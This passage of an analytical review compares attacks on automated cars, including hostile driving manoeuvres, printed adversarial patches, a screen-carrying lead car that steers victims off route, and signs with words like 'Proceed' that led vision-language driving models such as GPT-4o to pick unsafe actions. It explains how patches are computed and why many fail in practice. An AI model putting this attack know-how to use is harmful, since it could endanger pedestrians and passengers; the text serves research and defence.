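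Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues give two reasons to treat attacks on automated cars differently from attacks on human drivers. An attack that works on one car can be repeated on every car with the same software, and the attacker can predict that the victim car will not hit them. Both arguments depend on the simulation closely matching the real car. The researchers also used their own cruise control, which kept the same gap at all speeds, so the results do not show that any product on sale is vulnerable.

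### Why an unavoidable collision shows no defect

Suppose another vehicle suddenly pulls out and stops 4 metres ahead of a car that needs at least 8 metres to stop. If there is no room to steer around the other vehicle, the car will crash no matter how good its software is.

A crash is evidence of a defect only if defective software is more likely to crash than sound software in the same situation. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

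$$\frac{P(\text{crash} \mid \text{defective software})}{P(\text{crash} \mid \text{sound software})}$$

In an unavoidable collision, the probability of a crash is 1 whether the car's software is defective or sound, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the crash provides no information about the software. If a car with defective software would crash half the time and one with sound software 2% of the time, the ratio is 25, and a crash is strong evidence of a defect.

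Counting an unavoidable collision as a discovered vulnerability is misleading, because better software would not have prevented it. Such a collision can still kill someone, though, and an attacker may not care whether the software was at fault.

Whether a collision counts as "unavoidable" also depends on the point from which it is judged. A collision may be impossible to avoid once a hazard appears but easy to avoid by slowing down beforehand, as Ma and colleagues' tests with hidden road users showed. A fair standard therefore has to specify how cautious a driver should be before any hazard appears.

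Xiao and colleagues take their standard of a careful and competent driver from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Their program, CARS, generates a collision and then repeats the scene with the hostile car on the same path. In the repeat, a model of the careful driver replaces the car under test, following its original route and controlling only the speed. If the model avoids the collision, the original collision counts against the tested system.

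The main driver model brakes gently if it might be unable to stop if the hostile car braked hard, and brakes harder as a collision becomes imminent. The researchers repeated the check with a Japanese model of a careful driver and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances. They also applied all three checks to collisions from other programs.

| Program | Avoidable, main model | Avoidable, Japanese model | Avoidable, RSS | Hostile car's motion beyond physical limits |
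|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% of the time |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

According to the main model, more than half of the collisions from each of the three older methods were unavoidable. Many also required the hostile car to accelerate, brake or turn more sharply than the researchers' limits allowed. Counting collisions alone would not have revealed either problem. The comparison somewhat favours CARS, because its designers chose the standard and the other methods were built to produce collisions of any kind.

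The choice of driver model also affects the results. All three models avoided 73.8% of the CARS collisions, and none avoided 2.2%. Only one or two of the models avoided the remaining 24%, so whether those collisions count as avoidable depends on how carefully one expects a car to drive.

CARS does not guarantee that its collisions are avoidable. The reward that trains the hostile car, as the main text describes it, has no term for what a careful driver would do. It rewards the car for approaching steadily and then colliding, which tends to give the other car time to react. The researchers check afterwards whether a careful driver could have avoided the collision. When they applied the same hostile program to new kinds of road without retraining it, the share of avoidable collisions fell to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% on German roundabouts. Their model of a careful driver can only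 brake, so it may classify some collisions as unavoidable that a real driver would have avoided by steering.

The most important limitation for manoeuvre attacks is that the hostile car's path stays fixed when the careful driver takes over. A real attacker would see the careful driver slow down and might try something else. Although the test shows that a careful driver would have avoided this particular path, the same driver might not be safe from this attacker.

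### Which car caused the collision?

*KG-ASG* addresses a different problem in assigning blame, one that arises when several cars act together against one automated car. The program allows only one car, the primary adversary, to hit the car under test. Up to two support cars can block the tested car's escape routes or put pressure on it from behind, but they must not touch it.

A language model trained on descriptions of collisions chooses the type of conflict and gives each car its role. A separate program then picks a path for each car from 32 candidates, rejecting any that conflict with the road layout, traffic signals or physical limits on motion. If the car under test avoids the collision, the program uses the car's response to adjust the attack and tries again, up to five times. The scenes come from recorded traffic, rebuilt in the MetaDrive simulator.

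Keeping the roles separate greatly improved the quality of the results. An earlier version caused a collision in 92.8% of scenes, but the primary adversary caused it without a rule violation or a second collision in only 68.8% of scenes. The full version caused a collision in 92.6% of scenes and met this stricter standard in 92.2%.

However, these figures come from tests in which the car under test followed a set path and could not respond. By the argument above, a collision with a car that cannot brake is not evidence of how well it drives. Against a car with a learned driving policy, the success rate fell to 39.0%. Against three other controllers that could react, retrying after a failed attack raised the success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points.

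*KG-ASG* identifies which car collided but does not check whether a careful driver would have avoided the collision. *CARS* makes that check but uses only one hostile car at a time. A thorough study of attacks by several cars would need to identify the car that collided and also make this check.

The division into roles is also a poor fit for manoeuvre attacks on pedestrians, because ACERO's attacker car behaves like a support car. A rule that attributes the collision to whoever touches the victim car would make the pedestrian the adversary and the attacker car a helper.

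### How much of this research involves pedestrians?

Other studies of hostile driving provide very little evidence about collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. FailMaker's example involves a rock, D4+ counts crashes between cars in a line, and AV-Fuzzer controls only other vehicles and evaluates Apollo only on how it behaves towards them. Xiao and colleagues state that all the road users in their evaluation were vehicles. The collision descriptions used by KG-ASG include conflicts with vulnerable road users, a category that covers pedestrians and cyclists, but the program assigns its hostile roles to vehicles. This leaves ACERO's 29 collisions as the main published evidence that a car's manoeuvres can lead an automated car to hit a pedestrian or cyclist.

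Xiao and colleagues point out that adding pedestrians to a scene requires separate rules for realistic movement and responsibility. A person can stop or turn within a single step, so limits designed for cars don't work for pedestrians. A model of a careful driver would also need to specify how much to slow down for someone standing at the kerb who might step out.

Most of these studies also leave out blocked vision, which seems to matter most for pedestrians. In FailMaker, D4+ and CARS, the car under test receives the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so one vehicle cannot hide another road user from it. Adding a pedestrian to these tests would reproduce the danger only if the car had to detect the person with its own sensors.

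## How does a manoeuvre attack differ from a patch attack?

A manoeuvre attack changes the positions of vehicles on the road, whereas a patch attack changes how something in the scene looks. In a patch attack, the attacker prints a computed image and puts it where the victim car's camera will record it, for example on a road sign or a T-shirt.

The ACERO researchers present manoeuvres as more practical than patches. In their summary on *Security of Autonomous Vehicles*, a web page of CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, they argue that manoeuvres "look innocent to the outside observer", while earlier attacks required unrealistic steps that might arouse suspicion, such as carefully altering traffic signs. Patches do require such steps, but a computer can find them more efficiently than manoeuvres, and one printed patch may work on several vision models.

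### How a computer makes a patch

Patch attacks usually target the detector, which draws boxes around road users and gives each box a confidence score. The driving software discards boxes that score below a threshold, so a patch hides a person if it pushes the person's score below that threshold. Other patches make the detector report, with high confidence, an object that is not there, such as a stop sign.

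Jamshidiyan Tehrani gives a compact formula for the best patch:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\big[\,P(y \mid A(x, t, p))\,\big]$$

Here *p* is the patch, *x* is an image from a training collection *X*, and *t* is a random change of size, position or angle from a range *T*. *A* pastes the changed patch into the image, and *P* is the probability that the model then outputs the attacker's chosen answer *y*. 𝔼 is the average over many images and changes. To hide a person, the attacker instead minimises the score for "person", averaged in the same way.

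The averaging is necessary because the patch looks larger and its angle changes as the car approaches. A patch tuned to a single photograph would probably stop working a few frames later.

The program starts with a grey square or an ordinary picture, pastes it into a training image and runs the detector. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel of the patch would affect the result. It adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, then repeats the process with another image. To use invented numbers, making one pixel slightly redder might lower the score for "person" from 0.9000 to 0.8999. Thousands of such changes together can take the score below the threshold.

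ACERO has no gradient, so it has to try commands and compare the results. This is feasible because each command is only two numbers. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) computed patches of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 196,608 numbers to adjust. Trial and error would be impractical with so many, but with gradients each patch took 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics card. If every search in ACERO's pedestrian mission took the average time for Autoware, the researchers needed more than five hours of computing for each collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

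The attacker needs access to the model's inner workings to calculate gradients. Without it, the attacker can compute the patch on a similar model and hope that it also works on the real one. Jamshidiyan Tehrani did this with YOLOv5, a detector from the widely used YOLO family.

That patch also had to pass for a picture of a red camellia flower, so the calculation included a penalty:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + k\,\lVert p - d \rVert$$

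where *L* measures how far the detector's output is from the attacker's goal, *d* is the flower picture, and *k* sets how much the resemblance matters. The penalty has a similar purpose to ACERO's traffic rules, which is to keep the attack looking ordinary. But it allows a trade-off between resemblance and effect, whereas ACERO's rules are meant as fixed limits.

### One pedestrian at one crossing

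The car in the earlier example travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and needs 13.3 metres to stop. A person steps onto the crossing ahead of it. In the patch attack, the person is wearing a T-shirt with a patch on it. In the manoeuvre attack, the shirt is plain, and the attacker is driving a truck near the victim car.

Both attackers prepare off the road. The patch attacker computes an image, prints it and gets someone to wear it, while the manoeuvre attacker searches for a sequence of driving commands in a simulator.

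As the victim car approaches, its camera clearly records the person in the patched T-shirt, and its LiDAR, if fitted, measures where they are. If the truck is between the car and the person, neither sensor picks up the person.

The detector makes a mistake only in the patch attack, where the person is in the camera image but gets too low a score. With the truck, the image contains no person to detect.

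Next comes the tracker, which makes up for brief gaps in detection. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested trackers that start a record of an object after three or four frames in a row with a detection. These trackers delete the record only after 5, 6 or 40 frames in a row without one, depending on the settings. If the tracker already has a record of the person, a patch that works most of the time may not be enough. Suppose that the detector misses the person in a proportion *q* of frames, independently each time. The chance that it misses them in *R* particular frames in a row is

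$$q^R$$

If *q* is 90%, the chance is 53% for 6 frames and 1.5% for 40. If *q* is 70%, it is 12% for 6 frames and less than one in a million for 40. A truck blocks every frame while it is in the way, but it too must stay there long enough for the tracker to delete an existing record. If that takes 40 frames, the truck must stay for two seconds at 20 frames per second.

From this point on, the two attacks have the same effect, because the later modules have no pedestrian to respond to. To cause a collision, either attack must keep the pedestrian missing until the car is less than 13.3 metres away. After that, unless the car can steer around the pedestrian, it will hit them even if the patch stops working or the truck moves away.

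The attacks differ in whether the car still has information it could use. In the patch attack, LiDAR, radar or a different detector might find the person. In the manoeuvre attack, part of the crossing is out of view, so a better detector would not help and the car can only be cautious.

The two attacks also endanger different people. A patch on a shirt endangers the wearer, so the attacker has to get the shirt onto someone who doesn't know what it does. A manoeuvre attack can endanger anyone crossing the road.

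| | Manoeuvre attack | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the program optimises | A short sequence of pedal and steering commands | The colours of thousands of pixels |
| Knowledge needed | A working copy of the driving software to run in a simulator | The inner workings of the target model or a similar one |
| Physical object left behind | None, though both cars may keep records of the drive | A printed image, unless the attacker removes it |
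| Part of the software affected | Often what the sensors can pick up; sometimes tracking, prediction or planning | Usually the vision model; in some recent attacks, the choice of path |
| Need for a third party | Someone or something must be in the victim car's way at the right moment | The same for a collision; none if the aim is only to stop the car |
| Reuse on other systems | A blocked view affects any car, but a manoeuvre that exploits one program's settings may fail on another | Usually less effective on models other than the one used to compute the patch |
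| Possible defences | Slowing down when the view is blocked, remembering what is hidden, correcting poor settings | Comparing several sensors, tracking over time, rules that can overrule the model, filters that look for patches |

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, measured how well patches carry over from one detector to another. They counted an attack on an image as successful only if at least one person had no detection box overlapping them. A patch computed on YOLOv2 succeeded in 71% of images on YOLOv2 and in 31% to 56% on seven other detectors. Patches of random noise succeeded in 16% to 23%, so some of the effect comes just from covering part of a person.

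The usual measures would have made the patches look more effective, because they count a person as missed even when the detector draws the box slightly out of place or splits it into several smaller ones. Cao and colleagues point out that a car would still slow down or stop in either case.

### Patches that endanger pedestrians

The strongest evidence that a patch can lead to a car hitting a pedestrian comes from a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues. They adapted an existing T-shirt patch, which hides its wearer from detectors, for use against cars. Earlier patch designs generally gave equal weight to every size at which an object might appear in the image. Wang and colleagues instead used the sizes that a camera records during a steady approach, and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop anyway.

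They tested both versions in closed-loop simulation, with three detectors, three speeds and ten runs of each combination.

| Speed | Collisions with the original patch | Collisions with the adapted patch |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 2 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 16 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| All speeds | 42 of 90 (47%) | 74 of 90 (82%) |

Speed matters a lot because a faster car has to start braking further from the pedestrian. The pedestrian looks smaller at that distance, and the patches generally worked better there than close up.

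The simulated loop included tracking, planning and control, but not the detector. The researchers placed the patch digitally in real videos of a person and measured how often each detector missed the person at each distance. The simulator then removed the pedestrian from the detector's output at random, at the measured rates. Real misses probably come in clusters, so the chance of a long run of misses on a real road could be quite different. The driving software also used only the camera to find the pedestrian.

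The three detectors, YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, came out between 2016 and 2020. With YOLOv2, both patches led to a collision in every run at 30 and 35 mph, perhaps partly because the detector is weak. In the same study, YOLOv2 recognised an ordinary stop sign in only 31% of frames at 15 to 20 metres and in none beyond 20 metres. The collision rates compare the two patches only with each other, not with a plain T-shirt, so it is unclear how many of the collisions a patch caused.

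Jamshidiyan Tehrani describes another clothing patch, meant to make a driving program called Transfuser speed up and hit people standing in the road. In the simulation, the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani objects that this is unrealistic and makes the patch look more effective.

Cao and colleagues tested a printed patch on a real road. A person stood still, facing the car, with an A4 sheet on their chest. The car approached from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h. A phone inside the car filmed the approach, and the researchers ran detectors on the video. One detector, YOLOv4-tiny, reliably found the person when the sheet was blank. With the patch, it missed them for 2.3 seconds without a break, from about 4 metres away until the car reached them. Patches from three earlier studies hid the person for at most 0.4 seconds at a time.

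The test is good evidence that a printed patch can work outdoors, but weak evidence that it is dangerous. At 36 km/h, a car covers the last 4 metres in 0.4 seconds, less than the half-second reaction time in the earlier example. To stop in time, it would have had to start reacting more than 13 metres away, where the patch worked only intermittently. At 7 km/h, the same car could stop in about 1.3 metres, so it would have had plenty of time if it had detected the person at any point before the long gap began.

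#### A sign with ordinary words

Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, reports that a sign with the word "Proceed" could direct a self-driving model to drive through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. In the study behind that report, *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) digitally added signs to photographs from recorded drives and gave them to DriveLM, a driving program that uses a model that interprets images and text to choose an action, such as braking or turning left. No real or simulated car drove through a crosswalk in the study.

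OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the answer the attacker wanted in 82% of cases with the sign and 2% without it, on photographs that the researchers had not used to design the signs. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the figures were 51% with the sign and 33% without it. In one example, the model identified pedestrians crossing in front of the car but still chose to turn left. The researchers also tested printed signs on a small robot car, with another robot in its way and no people present.

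A wrong answer to one photograph does not necessarily lead to a collision, because the model might brake a moment later or another part of the car might intervene. Mobileye, a driving-technology company, told Ismail that such an attack would be a concern only if a car relied entirely on a model of this kind. A source at a self-driving company said no production car did so yet.

The sign is also a borderline case of a patch attack. People can read it, and Burbano and colleagues found it by trying different words and colours and comparing the model's answers. This method is closer to ACERO's trial and error than to the usual way of computing a patch.

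### Why many patches do not change how the car drives

Most research on patches measures only whether a model gives the wrong output. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for studies that also examined whether the whole vehicle failed. They found 21 among 9,748 papers. They excluded some papers because of where those were published, so the true number of such studies is probably higher.

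Wang and colleagues tested five combinations of stop-sign patch and detector. None of the patches made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, even though one had an average success rate of 71% against its detector, YOLOv2.

That average, taken over nine distance ranges from 4 to 45 metres, greatly overstates the patch's effect. In the five ranges beyond 20 metres, the detector could not find an ordinary stop sign either, so the average includes failures that would have happened without the patch. A sign with no patch would score 66% by the same measure. At 10 to 15 metres, where a car travelling at 25 mph could still stop, the patch succeeded in only 24% of frames.

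#### Rules that overrule the model

Even if a patch misleads a model for long enough, another part of the software may correct the error. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches on three open-source driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three, but those designed to steer it off course failed completely at first.

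In two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, a model predicts points for the car to drive through, and a simple controller turns these into steering commands. If the points lead too far from the planned GPS route, a rule makes the car follow the route instead. The patches changed the direction the model predicted but not how the car steered. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT still followed the bend without its rules, probably because of its controller.

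The researchers calculated that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. These rules were meant to correct the model's ordinary mistakes, so an attacker who studies only the vision model could easily overlook them.

The conditions otherwise favoured the attacker, who knew the inner workings of the vision model. The researchers also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, so sun and shade did not alter its colours. The study covers only two locations, and none of the patches was meant to endanger a pedestrian.

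#### Two people with half a patch each

Jamshidiyan Tehrani's patch was also meant to stop the car, by making its vision model falsely detect a stop sign. It never worked when one pedestrian wore it. When two pedestrians each wore half, the patch had no effect while they stood still, but it stopped the car in 5 of 10 runs when they walked alongside the car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani concludes that the false signal has to last for some time, which fits Wang and colleagues' findings about tracking.

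It is less clear that the computed pattern made a difference. The car stopped in 5 of 10 runs when the two pedestrians wore the patch, 3 of 10 when they wore the plain flower picture, and 1 of 10 when they wore no picture. With so few runs, the difference between the patch and the plain flower could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.65), and even the difference between the patch and no picture is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). The car's vision model also detected more stop signs per pedestrian with the plain flower than with the patch. A large red picture that stays in view may be enough without the computed pattern.

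#### Attacks on the choice of path

Bouzidi and colleagues attacked planning software that has no such rules. The four planners they tested use a neural network to score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the one with the highest score. An attacker only needs to raise the score of a dangerous path above that of the safe one, and does not have to hide anyone from the planner. If the safe path scores 0.62 and a dangerous one 0.58 (invented numbers), changing the difference between them by just over 0.04 is enough.

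One version of the attack changed pixels throughout the front camera's image by amounts too small to notice. The other pasted a patch onto vehicles in the image. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

| Planner | Before and after pixel changes | Before and after the patch | With a random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% | 2.2% |
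| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% | 2.6% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% | 0.7% |

(The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but in the results that figure is the share of scenes in which a planner drove off the road.)

The pixel changes had a much larger effect, but an attacker could make them only by breaking into the camera feed. Someone with that much access might have simpler ways to cause a crash. The patch is the fairer comparison with a manoeuvre attack, and it had a substantial effect on DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug but hardly any on GTRS-DP. The researchers call the patch a physical attack, but they pasted it into recorded images rather than printing it. The results count collisions of any kind, so they do not show how often a pedestrian would have been hit.

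### Why 82% and 8.5% measure different things

The adapted T-shirt patch led to a collision with a pedestrian in 82% of runs, while 8.5% of the breaches that Song and colleagues found involved hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. These figures don't show which kind of attack is more dangerous, because the first is a share of runs and the second is a share of breaches.

The 82% is the success rate of finished patches, each tested repeatedly in a scene set up for it. The 8.5% is 29 of the 341 breaches that ACERO's searches found. A figure comparable to the 82% would require repeating each of those 29 manoeuvres many times. We can't tell from the 8.5% whether the result would be close to zero or close to 100%.

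The 8.5% also depends on which other missions the researchers ran. If they had run only the pedestrian mission, 28 of the 29 breaches (97%) would have involved a pedestrian or cyclist being hit, though the manoeuvres themselves would have been no more dangerous.

ACERO's other figure is that 2.8% of searches in the pedestrian mission ended in such a collision. The comparable figure for patches would be the share of attempts to compute a patch that produce a working one, so the 2.8% can't be compared with the 82% either.

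None of these studies made a fair comparison of the two attacks, which would use the same driving software, crossing and pedestrian for both and include control runs for each (for the patch, a plain T-shirt).

### How low is the attacker's liability?

Song and colleagues call the manoeuvres "low liability" for the attacker, but liability depends largely on what a driver knew and intended, and ACERO's constraints don't account for either.

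Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, for example, defines dangerous driving as driving far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, where the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Courts must also consider any circumstances that the prosecution can show the driver knew about. Braking gently in front of another car may be harmless in itself, but it could count as dangerous driving if the driver knew that the car behind was automated, that a pedestrian was there, and that the braking would make the car fail to detect the pedestrian.

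Intending to hurt someone is far more serious. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, classes purposely or knowingly causing another person's death as murder, whether or not the killer also broke a traffic rule.

An attacker who chose a manoeuvre because of how the victim car's software would respond has a weak argument that the software caused the death. Many legal systems hold people responsible for crimes they commit through an unwitting person, such as a courier who does not know he is delivering poison. It would be odd to treat an attacker more leniently for using a machine instead, although courts have yet to settle how these principles apply to a car that makes its own driving decisions.

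Staged crashes are the closest everyday parallel to a manoeuvre attack. In a common version, a driver brakes suddenly so that the car behind runs into them, and then claims on the other driver's insurance. The scheme works because people tend to blame the driver behind. Staging a crash is a crime, and the charges become more serious if someone is hurt. But laws written for staged crashes may not cover a manoeuvre attack. New York's offence of staging a motor vehicle accident, for example, applies to insurance fraud, which an attacker who only wants to hurt a pedestrian would not be committing. Prosecutors would then have to rely on the general laws against killing and injuring people.

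The constraints give the attacker some deniability. After a single collision, with no evidence of planning, a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent, and the victim car's owner or manufacturer would probably get the blame at first. But none of the constraints measures how the driving looks to a witness.

The preparations also leave evidence. The attacker has to obtain the victim car's software and run many simulations, and an automated attacker car would have to store its planned commands. The victim car may have recorded the attacker car's movements, and its manufacturer would have a strong financial reason to examine the recording. A second collision involving the same driver would look much more suspicious than the first.

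A patch attack is riskier for the attacker than a manoeuvre attack in one respect, because a printed pattern that matches a file on the attacker's computer is hard to explain innocently. But a patch can also have an innocent explanation. In Jamshidiyan Tehrani's simulations, two people wearing T-shirts with an ordinary picture of a flower sometimes made the car stop.

Civil claims are easier to prove than crimes. In many countries, an injured pedestrian only has to show that the attacker's carelessness probably contributed to the collision, not that the attacker intended it. A driver who followed every rule on ACERO's list could still lose such a case.

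## Can driving and visual tampering be combined?

Manoeuvre attacks and patch attacks can be combined by having a vehicle carry the computed image. The attacker can then control when the image is in the victim car's view, for how long and from what angle.

Since 2024, researchers have tested several attacks that combine driving manoeuvres with visual tampering. They counted diverted journeys, needless braking and crashes with vehicles, but none measured how often the victim car hit a pedestrian.

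### A lead car that steers the car behind it

The fullest combination is JackZebra, a program that Sun, Li and colleagues present in *Beyond Crash* (2026). The attacker car drives ahead of the victim car with a screen on its back, like the digital advertising displays some vehicles already carry. The screen shows computed images that make the victim car's software steer left, steer right or go straight on. A rear-facing camera on the attacker car films the victim car, and the program changes the image in response. The aim is to lead the victim car along a different route to a place the attacker has chosen.

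Sun and colleagues contrast JackZebra with earlier attacks, including ACERO, which aim for an immediate failure such as a crash. JackZebra is meant to keep the victim car driving normally throughout the diversion. The main danger is to the passenger, who may not know the city well enough to notice the change of route.

The attacker prepares five images offline, each for a different steering direction, using street scenes from the target area. The program computes them in much the same way as other patches, but at intervals it also alters the background and the victim car's other inputs, such as GPS signals, in whatever way weakens the image most. It then improves the image under those conditions. An image that still works after this is more likely to work in unfamiliar light, weather and traffic.

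During the attack, the program estimates how far the victim car is from the attacker's route and which way it is pointing. It then calculates the steering correction needed and displays the image that comes closest to producing it. In one example, the victim car was supposed to turn left at a junction, but the attacker wanted it to go straight. When the victim car began to drift left, the program switched to an image that induces a slight right turn. Once the victim car was through the junction, the program returned to the straight-ahead image. ACERO does its trial and error in a simulator beforehand, whereas JackZebra keeps correcting the victim car on the road.

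The attacker car also obeys traffic rules. At a red light or stop sign, it stops and switches off the screen so that the victim car's software behaves as usual.

#### How often the diversion worked

Sun and colleagues tested JackZebra in CARLA on two driving programs, SimLingo and TCP. SimLingo uses a model that processes both images and language, and TCP is one of the programs that Wong and colleagues attacked with patches. For each of 13 ordinary routes, Sun's team planned three diversions, with one, two or three junctions. A diversion succeeded if the victim car came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination before time ran out.

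| Junctions on the diversion | SimLingo diverted | TCP diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Total | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

Longer diversions failed more often, because the victim car could return to its own route at each junction. The three-junction results correspond to a success rate of about 92% per junction. At that rate, a ten-junction diversion would work about 42% of the time. This estimate is rough, because some of the failures were crashes of the simulation software. Others happened when traffic lights or other vehicles separated the two cars, or when the road was too narrow.

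It is unclear how much of the success was due to the images. After the program changed the image, the victim car's steering shifted in the intended direction 73% of the time for SimLingo and 78% for TCP. If the images had no effect, one would expect about 50%, so they seem to influence the steering without fully controlling it. But the researchers do not report a control run in which the lead car took the same route with a blank screen. A driving program trained on examples might follow the vehicle in front anyway.

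The TCP result is also surprising, because TCP's GPS rule kept Wong and colleagues' patches from changing its steering. Sun and colleagues do not discuss this rule, so their version of TCP may not have included it.

The victim car completed the diversion in 11 of the 14 weather and light conditions tested on a single route. Heavy rain blurred the image in two of the other three, and in the third a low sun reflected off the back of the attacker car and changed the image's colours.

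The victim car mostly drove normally during the attack. It ran none of seven red lights but failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs. It obeyed all five when it drove the same routes without the attack. In both failures, it stopped behind the attacker car and then did not stop again at the sign. This is the study's most relevant result for pedestrians, who often cross at such junctions, but the researchers do not say whether anyone was crossing.

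The attacker needs to know the inner workings of the victim car's driving model or a similar one. Images computed on one version of the TCP model also worked on two others. One of these completed all four test diversions, and the other completed two and covered 79% and 89% of the remaining two. Because all three were versions of the same program, the test is more like attacking a car after a software update than attacking another manufacturer's car.

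#### The test with small cars

Sun and colleagues also tried the images indoors on a Donkey Car, a small model car for experiments with self-driving software. TCP steered it from a separate computer, and a second model car drove ahead with a phone as its screen. The victim car was always instructed to go straight.

Without the images, the car's average steering angle stayed within 1.4 degrees of straight ahead. The left image turned the wheels 20.5 degrees to the left on average. The right image turned them 13.1 degrees to the right in one room and 10.0 degrees in the other. This is fairly good evidence that an image shown on a real screen and captured by a real camera can steer a car. But the images appeared in a preset order, so the test did not include JackZebra's most distinctive feature, choosing the next image by watching the victim car. The test also had no junctions or destinations.

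In JackZebra, the attacker drives ahead of the victim car, keeping the screen in view at a steady distance and leading the way through each junction, while the images on the screen cause the steering errors. Neither the driving nor the images would be much use alone for a long diversion, because a fixed patch soon passes out of sight and a car with no screen has no obvious way to make the victim car turn off its route.

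#### Smoothing the camera image

The researchers tested one defence, a filter called local gradient smoothing. It blurs areas of the camera image where colour or brightness changes unusually sharply, as it typically does in computed patches. The filter is fast enough for driving because it takes about 11 milliseconds per frame, and a program that handles 20 frames a second has 50 milliseconds for each. One alternative takes about 200 milliseconds.

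With the filter, diversions succeeded on 9 of 14 one-junction routes, down from 13 of 14 without it. The main results list only 13 such routes, and the researchers do not explain the extra one. Four routes changed from success to failure, and none changed from failure to success. If the filter had no effect, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight, so the drop could be due to chance.

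Even if the drop is real, it makes the filter look more useful than it was. On those four routes, the victim car covered 98% to 99% of the diversion before drifting off it. The attack failed by the study's definition, but a passenger would still have ended up almost exactly where the attacker wanted.

The filter may also have been too weak for a fair test. Sun and colleagues report a blur with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the unit is pixels, as is usual, each pixel keeps more than 99.99% of its own value, so the filter barely changes the image. This would explain why, after filtering, colour and brightness still changed about ten times as sharply in the patch area as in its surroundings. A stronger blur might work better, but it could also hide details that the car needs.

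### Making a parked car seem to pull out

An attacker car can provoke a reaction from the victim car by swerving towards it. Visual tampering can make the attacker car appear to swerve towards the victim car while standing still.

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines a parked car with two pieces of cardboard placed at calculated positions around it. Earlier attacks on prediction required the attacker to drive along a precise path. The cardboard reflects the victim car's laser pulses, which causes small errors in the parked car's detected position and heading. These errors change from one reading to the next, so the prediction module processes the parked car as if it were moving into the road.

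The attack had a "collision rate" of up to 63% on recorded drives. This is the share of cases in which the parked car's predicted path crossed the victim car's planned path, and no vehicles actually collided. The planner's response is a better measure of the danger. In a test with 400 planned paths, more than half changed to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a change of lane.

Lou and colleagues then drove a test car with LiDAR past a parked Tesla at about 5 and 10 km/h and ran the driving software on the recordings. They counted the attack as a success if it changed the planned path by more than a metre. It succeeded in 18 of 20 drives with the cardboard in the calculated positions and in none of 10 with the cardboard in random positions. This control shows that cardboard near a car was not enough by itself. The positions also had to be fairly exact, since the attack worked in only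 one of five drives when the researchers moved the cardboard by 30 centimetres.

The attacker does not drive in this attack, so the effect comes entirely from the cardboard and the victim car's approach. A sudden swerve or acceleration could endanger a pedestrian, but the researchers did not test this.

#### A screen that shifts the car's apparent position

The attack in *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a monitor on the back of the attacker car itself. The monitor plays an ordinary advertisement with a few computed frames inserted. One frame makes the victim car's detector draw the box around the attacker car slightly to one side. The next few make the box disappear.

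The tracker registers the shifted box as the attacker car starting to move sideways. When the box disappears, the tracker handles this as a brief missed detection and keeps moving its record of the car in the same direction. By the time the detector finds the car again, the record has moved too far away to match. The tracker then has to start a new record, which takes several more frames.

Tracking usually protects a car against patches, but here it makes a brief error last much longer. If the tracker keeps a record for two seconds after losing the object, a car at 36 km/h covers 20 metres before the false movement ends.

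The attacker can use this to make a parked car seem to pull out, so that the victim car brakes for no reason. The attacker can also make a car directly ahead seem to move aside, so that the victim car drives into it.

Ma, Wang and colleagues filmed approaches to a real car with a 32-inch monitor and ran Apollo's detector and tracker on the videos. The attack worked in 79% of the videos, which covered 72 combinations of position, light and background. An earlier method for computing the images never worked. The attack succeeded more often at making the car seem to pull out (87%) than at making it seem to move aside (70.5%).

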